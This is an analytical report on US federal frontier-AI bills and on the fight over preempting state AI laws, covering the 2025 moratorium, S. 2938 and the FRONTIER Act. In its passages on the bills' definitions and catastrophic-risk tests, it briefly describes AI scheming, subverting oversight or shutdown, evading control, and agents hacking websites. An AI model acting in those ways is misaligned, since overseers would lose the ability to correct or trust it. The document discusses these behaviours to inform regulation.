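# Federal frontier AI bills from Democrats and bipartisan sponsors as alternatives to preempting state law

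## What is federal preemption of state AI law, and why did congressional Democrats oppose it?

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It became the central dispute over AI legislation in the United States in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Democrats opposed the ban, led in the Senate by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Ed Markey of Massachusetts. The Senate dropped it in July 2025, but President Trump and his allies in Congress have since pursued preemption in other ways. Meanwhile, members of both parties have drafted federal bills that would impose duties on the companies building the most capable AI models, which raises the question of what should happen to existing state laws.

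### Preemption, moratoriums, floors and ceilings

Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law, and implied when courts infer from the statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to override it. Courts draw that inference where federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules (nuclear safety, for instance), where a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or where a state law obstructs Congress's goals.

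Congress can limit these effects with a savings clause, which specifies the state laws a federal statute leaves in force. It can also choose between a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, and a federal ceiling, which they may not. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, offers the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor. The act sets a national baseline, and California used authority preserved under it to adopt stricter vehicle emissions rules. The Congressional Research Service warns that courts may find implied preemption even of state laws that a statute's preemption clause does not reach, so a bill that doesn't mention state law may still preempt it.

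In this debate, a moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period. Like ordinary preemption, it relies on the supremacy of federal law. Alvarez explains that ordinary preemption replaces a state rule with a federal one, whereas a moratorium suspends the states' authority and need not put anything in its place. This difference mattered greatly to the moratorium's opponents.

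### The state laws at stake

Three state laws directly regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, all three require developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and take steps to reduce those risks. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, California sets deadlines that vary with severity, and only Illinois requires outside evaluation.

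No governor had signed any of these bills when the fight in Congress began. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was still debating the moratorium. SB 53 became law that September, the RAISE Act in December, and the Illinois bill in 2026. Senators debating preemption in the summer of 2025 therefore talked mostly about children's safety, deepfakes and robocalls, and much less about frontier models.

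### The moratorium in the budget bill

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on 22 May 2025 as section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. Sullivan (2025) gave the vote as 215 to 214 in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. The section barred states and localities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Alvarez objects that the definitions were broad enough to cover virtually any computational tool. The House text exempted state criminal law, but the Senate version left out that exemption.

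In the Senate, the provision had to fit the rules of budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if its provisions concern federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. His June text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme and made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI rules, as Roll Call reported in *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The version that the Senate parliamentarian approved replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause", Axios reported in *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025).

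Supporters and opponents also disagreed about how much money a state could lose by defying the pause. Cruz's committee said the pause was voluntary and bound only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. An opposing analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the text would freeze the entire $42.45 billion BEAD programme until states certified compliance. It gave the example of Utah, which already had AI laws and a $317 million allocation.

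By late June some Republicans opposed the provision too, including 17 governors. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it. Axios, in *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025), reported that three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Josh Hawley of Missouri, had signed a letter asking their leader, John Thune, to remove it. If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, four Republican votes would be enough. Hawley would introduce his own AI bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that September.

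Cruz then tried to win Blackburn over, and on 29 June the two agreed on amendment 2602. It cut the period to five years and exempted certain "generally applicable" state laws, including those on child safety online and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But the list ended with a qualifier, which protected laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The Institute for Law and AI argued that the comma before that phrase made the qualifier apply to every item on the list, in a comment reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Blackburn wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice, but the Act would probably have failed this test because it falls almost entirely on AI companies.

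On 30 June Cantwell and Markey filed amendment 2763, which would have struck the whole provision. Venzke (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, urged senators to vote for it, but the Senate never adopted it. That night Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz and put her name to amendment 2814, which Cantwell's office describes as the same amendment under new sponsorship. *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (Bill Sponsor, 2025) lists Blackburn as its proposer, and *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* (Inside Privacy) names Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, alongside her. The Senate adopted amendment 2814 by 99 votes to 1 shortly after four in the morning on 1 July 2025.

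Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this vote "a clear rejection" of the ten-year moratorium. That fairly describes what happened to section 43201(c), but the margin is weak evidence of how many senators oppose preemption itself. Cruz also voted to strike the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported that he had withdrawn the compromise after losing Blackburn's support, and that he believed it could have "passed easily" with it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only no vote. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who welcomed the moratorium's removal, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier.

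Blackburn's reason for leaving the deal supports the same reading. She objected to the timing, saying in a statement that MeriTalk quoted in *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. Alvarez, an opponent of the moratorium, likewise blames its defeat on vague drafting and the awkward workarounds that reconciliation required, and warns against reading the vote count as near-unanimous opposition to a ban.

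### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz returned to the subject in September 2025 with a legislative framework. One of its five pillars was to "prevent burdensome state AI regulations", as Roll Call reported in *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. In mid-November House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea a day after the news broke.

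On 20 November, Markey and Elizabeth Warren, the other senator from Massachusetts, wrote to their Democratic colleagues, asking them to oppose any version of the defence bill that contained the moratorium and telling them that Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome (Markey and Warren, 2025). Republicans needed Democratic votes because the bill required 60 votes in the Senate outside reconciliation, and they held fewer than 60 seats. House Republicans dropped the moratorium, and the House passed the defence bill without it on 10 December.

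The next day, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to the "non-deployment" part of their broadband funding. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a new federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI developers, which would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. Finally, the order directed Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states'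 own use of AI.

The executive order cannot preempt state law directly, the way the moratorium would have, because preemption has to come from federal statutes or from rules that agencies make under them, according to Mondaq's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations*. Of the agencies with tasks due by 11 March 2026, only the Justice Department was on time, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The broadband penalty and the Federal Communications Commission's proceeding were held up because both depend on the Commerce Department's list, which was late.

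The task force's first case concerns Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that the order singles out. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit against the law by Elon Musk's company xAI, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A magistrate judge then suspended penalties under the law without ruling on the merits. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that Colorado's attorney general had joined the request for a pause because state legislators might replace the law.

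Democrats answered the order with two short bills. Markey's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025), which he introduced on 17 December with ten cosponsors, would forbid the use of federal funds to implement, administer or enforce the order. He also filed the text as an amendment to a spending package, according to his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025). In the House, Don Beyer of Virginia introduced the *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) on 20 March. It would also cut off funding, and it declares that the order "shall have no force or effect". Brian Schatz of Hawaii leads the Senate version. The House bill has 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in its 2026 entry on the bill. Neither bill would place any duty on an AI developer or prevent a later Congress from preempting state law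 by statute.

### The arguments

Supporters of one national rule start with the cost of complying with many. Trump's order describes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that burdens start-ups most, and says some state laws push models towards ideological bias or reach beyond the state's borders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Cruz's committee in September 2025 that the patchwork gives "more power" to large companies because they can afford to comply. Supporters also point to competition with China. The Congressional Research Service notes that advocates of preemption in any industry tend to cite the expertise of federal agencies.

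Democrats objected mainly that the moratorium and the order would remove state laws without replacing them. Cantwell said that the order would leave consumers "without any protection" against AI-powered fraud and deepfakes. Democrats also doubted that Congress would fill the gap. Markey and Warren cited its "repeated failure" to pass technology regulation, and Blackburn had made a similar complaint on the Senate floor before the July vote. Alvarez partly blames the industry for that record, saying that companies that now deplore the patchwork opposed federal privacy bills that would have preempted many state laws.

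Cantwell also objected that the Blackburn–Cruz amendment would block older laws that few people would think of as AI regulation. A Senate Commerce Committee release lists dozens of them. Arkansas, for example, has banned telemarketing by automatic dialler and recorded message since 1981. Cantwell's staff argued that because such a law treats machines differently from human callers, it would not count as "generally applicable" and the five-year pause would have blocked it. This is an advocate's reading that no court ever tested, but the breadth of the definitions makes it plausible. Her staff conceded in the same release that state privacy laws would mostly have survived, losing only their provisions on automated decisions.

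The patchwork argument seems strongest where state laws differ. For frontier models, they differ less than talk of 50 regimes implies. CSIS found the state frameworks converging on the same few obligations, with disagreement mainly over definitions, scope and outside evaluation. That weakens the case for urgency, but it also means a single federal standard would be fairly easy to write. Inconsistent state rules are a reason to adopt such a standard, but the moratorium did not contain one. When Cruz presented his framework in September, he did not say what a federal standard would include.

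Senator Cantwell supported a federal AI framework. On the night the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the AI moratorium, she said the result would allow work on "a new federal framework" to advance American leadership in AI while protecting consumers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). She later criticized the "overly broad preemption" in Trump's executive order and called for "a bipartisan national AI framework" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*). Her wording does not rule out narrower preemption, and in 2026 she developed her own framework. Other Democrats emphasized the states' freedom to act. Axios observed that the party's resistance to the order exposed a harder task for Congress, agreeing on its own plan and how far it should go (*Senate Dems fight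 back on Trump's AI order*, 2025).

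## What would the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill require of AI developers?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, three months after the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium. The five-section bill would give the Department of Energy broad access to frontier models, but it sets no safety standard and does not mention state law.

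### Duties on developers

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual calculations). A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up that substantially modified a very large open-source model would be covered along with the company that trained it.

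Each covered developer would have to participate in the programme and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the programme needs. That may include the system's code, training data, weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and details of its architecture and training, though the Secretary could request much less.

Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. Deploying a system means releasing it (including as open source), selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody, so purely internal use doesn't count.

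The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. It applies to refusing the Secretary's requests as well as to unlawful deployment, so a developer that withheld its weights would be fined even if it never released the model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the fine high enough that companies would not treat it as a cost of doing business. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate of $365 million a year. The bill provides no other sanction, so its deterrent effect would depend largely on how far above the minimum a court was willing to go.

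The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, assessed the bill favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). But MIRI objects that developers need not disclose anything before they start training a model or using it internally. The bill's definition of a developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary could arguably request information about a model that is still in training. However, officials would first have to learn that the training run existed, and the bill does not require anyone to tell them.

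### The Energy Department programme

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Program staff would run standardised and classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". They would attack models with jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards) at least as strong as those expected in the real world, and arrange independent and blind assessments where feasible. They would give developers a formal report on the risks found and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems, but the bill does not oblige developers to follow the recommendations.

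An adverse AI incident can involve a loss of control, scheming, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will weaponise the system. "Significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets counts too, as do attempts at any of these. The bill defines three of the terms involved in some detail:

- A **loss-of-control scenario** is one in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from its operators' rules, alters safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.
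- **Scheming behaviour** is behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
- **Artificial superintelligence** is AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, three characteristics together. It can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and it could potentially modify itself in ways that plausibly escape human control.

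The first definition is very broad because only its last item mentions harm. Read literally, it would include a chatbot that ignored an instruction to answer in French. This breadth matters less because the bill sets no penalty for a loss of control. The definition affects what the testers look for and report to Congress.

The Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It must also outline proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or extra funding that permanent oversight would need. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

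If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the programme must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department would have to set out the nationalization option, but it would have no power to take over a company, and Congress would have to decide whether to act. MIRI took the clause as a sign that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence, while Biometric Update called it perhaps the most controversial part of the bill.

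### Participation is different from approval

Several press reports described the bill as a system of government approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the bill would bar a model from consumer use until it met "required safety criteria". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that a system would be kept out of use until its developer showed that it complied with the department's programme.

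The text contains no such criteria. Its ban depends on what the developer does, not on the test results. If the department's report concluded that a model could help terrorists make a weapon, a developer that had participated fully and handed over everything requested could still release the model the next day without violating this law. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* was closer to the text in reporting that developers "could not deploy until complying with its requirements".

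The department might still be able to delay a release. The bill never defines "participate", so a Secretary could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is finished, and the testers have no deadline. Repeated requests for information could also delay a release. A developer would probably challenge either tactic in court, and the text gives little guidance on who would win.

In September 2023 the two senators published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Under S. 2938, the department would gather evidence first. The Secretary would only have to make recommendations about licensing, which Congress could then enact or ignore.

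### What the bill's silence means for state law

S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so it does not expressly override any state law. It also has no savings clause, so courts could still find implied preemption.

Courts would have little reason to find that S. 2938 preempts much state law. A seven-year testing programme meant to inform Congress is hard to read as a complete system of regulation that leaves no room for the states. Developers could also obey both sets of rules, for instance by publishing the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and giving the Energy Department their model weights. Because the bill sets no pass mark, developers would also have no federal clearance to cite in arguing that a state may not forbid a model's release.

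Secrecy is a more likely source of conflict, because the federal tests may be classified while the state laws aim to make developers' safety practices public. If a classified test revealed a dangerous capability and a state then demanded that the developer describe the model's risks, the developer could claim that federal secrecy rules prevented it from answering fully. A savings clause could have addressed this conflict.

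In practice, the bill would work much like a federal floor, though without a written guarantee for stricter state laws. It also would not stop the Justice Department's task force from continuing to sue states over those laws under Trump's executive order, or a later Congress from adding preemption to the permanent oversight plan.

### The 10^26 threshold

Whether the bill covers a model depends only on how much computation was used to train it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. About two of the six come from running the data forward through the network, and about four from working backwards to adjust the weights. In models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

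Take a model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

That total is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would fall to 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would have no duties for that model, although the two versions would probably perform almost identically. The rule of thumb covers only the initial training on text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that improves a model's skills through trial and reward, adds to the total, and the bill's phrase "trained using" seems broad enough to include it.

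The threshold was supposed to catch only the most advanced models, but it now misses some of them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

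The bill might therefore make Anthropic a covered developer because of its largest models but give the Secretary no right to demand the weights of its other models. This gap will probably widen as algorithms improve, because developers will need less computation to reach a given level of capability.

The sponsors expected the threshold to need changing, but they made it hard to change. The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition by rule, but the rule takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary bill, the resolution must pass both chambers and be signed by the president. Most agency rules stand unless Congress acts to block them. The approval requirement keeps the Secretary from extending the law to small companies without Congress's consent, but it could also leave the threshold at 10^26 for years after everyone agreed it was wrong.

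Lowering the threshold would create other problems. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected in November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs because he said it would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. The article put leading models at about 10²⁷. Kaplan's post proposed an alternative for voluntary limits on AI development that would also suit a statute. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would look at what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they perform. Such tests would track danger more closely than a count of operations does, but a developer could not know in advance whether the law would cover a planned model.

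### Arguments over the bill

Hawley presented the bill mainly as a way to inform Congress and the public about risks that his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) described as growing "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal was harsher about the industry, accusing companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told FedScoop that the bill was a serious attempt at transparency and accountability.

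A year later, the sponsors made a more concrete argument in a letter to congressional leaders. They cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems, and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Opponents usually reply that regulation would slow American companies down. Solender reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), Cruz preferred a "sandbox" bill that would relieve AI companies of regulation and had the technology industry's support.

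This objection is not very strong against S. 2938 in particular, because the bill reaches only a few companies and does not let the department reject a model. Developers of open models would lose little by handing over weights they were about to publish. Delay is the more serious problem, because the bill does not limit how long testing may take.

Defenders of the bill probably worry too little about the security of the weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and can try to remove its safeguards. A government store holding several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies, yet S. 2938 has no rules on how the department must store them, who may see them or when it must delete them. The best reply is that the department already handles classified research, and that "on request" allows it to test a model on the developer's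 own computers without taking a copy, but the bill requires neither safeguard.

The bill authorises no funding or staff, although the department must have the programme running within 90 days. Biometric Update notes that the department already has some of the world's most capable supercomputers and long experience of national security research, but it would still need people who can test frontier models. The bill leaves the question of extra resources to the Secretary's later plan.

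Testing before release also has limits, however well the department does it. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Biometric Update, urged Congress to combine it with reports of harmful incidents after release. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident at length but never requires developers to report one. New York's RAISE Act does require incident reports. MIRI adds that the plan for permanent oversight should cover superintelligence developed abroad, which the current text does not require.

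### The bill's status and the Blackburn draft

S. 2938 was referred to Cruz's Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call reported in October 2025 that Cruz was still interested in a moratorium on state laws. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the referral as the bill's latest action. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote in mid-September, shortly before a recess that ran past the November elections. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

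In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. It incorporates Hawley's evaluation bill, as Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* reported, and would create a programme of the same name in the Energy Department. But the draft would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn called for "one federal rulebook", which fits her reason for abandoning the moratorium deal in 2025.

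Her draft also includes the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced on the same day as S. 2938. That bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. On its own, it would set a federal floor, since it displaces state law only where they conflict and permits stronger state protections, as the law firm Leake & Andersson explains in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

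Blackburn's draft shows that the evaluation programme could be included in a law that preempts state law as easily as in one that doesn't. But the programme alone would be a poor replacement for the state frontier laws, because much of what the department learned about each model would be kept secret. If Congress replaced the state laws with the programme, it would also have to add equivalent disclosure duties, or the public would know less about frontier models than it does now.

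## Would the House's frontier AI bills override state laws or set a minimum?

The main House bill on frontier AI started as an override of state law, but its latest version would set a federal minimum. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would override a narrower set of state rules. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released her own revision, which would keep stricter state laws in force. A separate bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also set a minimum and would give the government more power over developers.

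### The June draft

Trahan wrote the Great American AI Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the 269-page draft went well beyond frontier models to cover workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. Its main provisions would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned retaliation against whistleblowers.

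The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Congress would write similar duties into federal law, and state attorneys general would help enforce them. The draft would preempt other state laws aimed specifically at model development. Trahan's office named two from California. AB 2013 makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark generated images, audio and video. States would keep their laws on AI deployment and use, along with product liability claims and general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. The preemption would expire after three years, a limit meant to make Congress return to the subject.

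Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have imposed federal duties in place of the state laws it displaced, but the exchange was uneven. Voluntary federal standards would have replaced California's watermarking rule, and smaller developers would no longer have had to describe their training data. The line between development and deployment was also hard to draw. If a state required companies to train their chatbots not to encourage self-harm, the state could call that a product rule, while a developer could call it a training rule.

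The draft split Democrats and safety groups. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". But Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the draft as a starting point for a better bill, and the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called it "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet".

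Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, took a position between the two camps. He judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written. He objected to how much state law the draft would preempt in exchange for the federal duties, which left room for a deal if the sponsors narrowed the preemption.

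### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, and those in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

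| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report risks from internal use |
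| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an independent verification organisation |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer must pass both tests to leave the bottom tier, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay there. It would have to publish a report on each model, but not a safety framework.

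A framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California's SB 53 uses similar figures, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

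The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough. The test in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

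That test could be lenient towards a popular product. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people, for an expected toll of ten deaths a year. If an evaluator valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, and a model worth billions of dollars to its users could easily pass. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for these assessments and could use them to demand more caution, but the statute doesn't require that.

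The IVO would report to the department and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the planned response was adequate. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to adopt the recommendations, but the department's rules on IVOs must address when corrective action is mandatory.

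The developer would also choose its own IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to go easy on a client it wants to keep. The bill tries to counter this by requiring IVOs to be independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, the bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a disaster, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

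Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do this work at first, because a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist. The bill's timetable partly supports that concern. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers do not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for clients. If the department took the full 180 days, assessments might not have to begin until about 18 months after enactment, or later if no suitable organisation applied.

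The bill also uses the same 10^26 threshold as the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill but makes it harder to correct, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that threshold. The bill would miss those models unless Congress amended it.

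Its emergency powers go further than anything in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and would need a new finding to continue. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

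Developers could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. They could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so use of the power would depend heavily on one cabinet member's willingness to act against a leading American company.

### What the July bill would override

Section 9 would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the section targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

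This preemption is much narrower than the June draft's. California's training-data and watermarking laws would probably survive, since neither is mainly about catastrophic risk. State protections for whistleblowers probably would too, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section of its own. But the June preemption would have ended after three years, and the July summary gives no end date, so states might permanently lose control of this smaller area.

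The word "new" is also awkward because, on an ordinary reading, it would exempt laws that states have already passed, including all three that Trahan's office names. Her office evidently means the clause to cover them anyway. A court would give more weight to the statute's wording than to a summary, so the drafters would do well to state what happens to existing laws.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties. But a state could not sue if the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation, and a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold. The state's suit could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a federal settlement on easy terms might end the state's case as well. This is a serious weakness for Democrats who distrust the current Justice Department, which is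 suing to overturn a state AI law.

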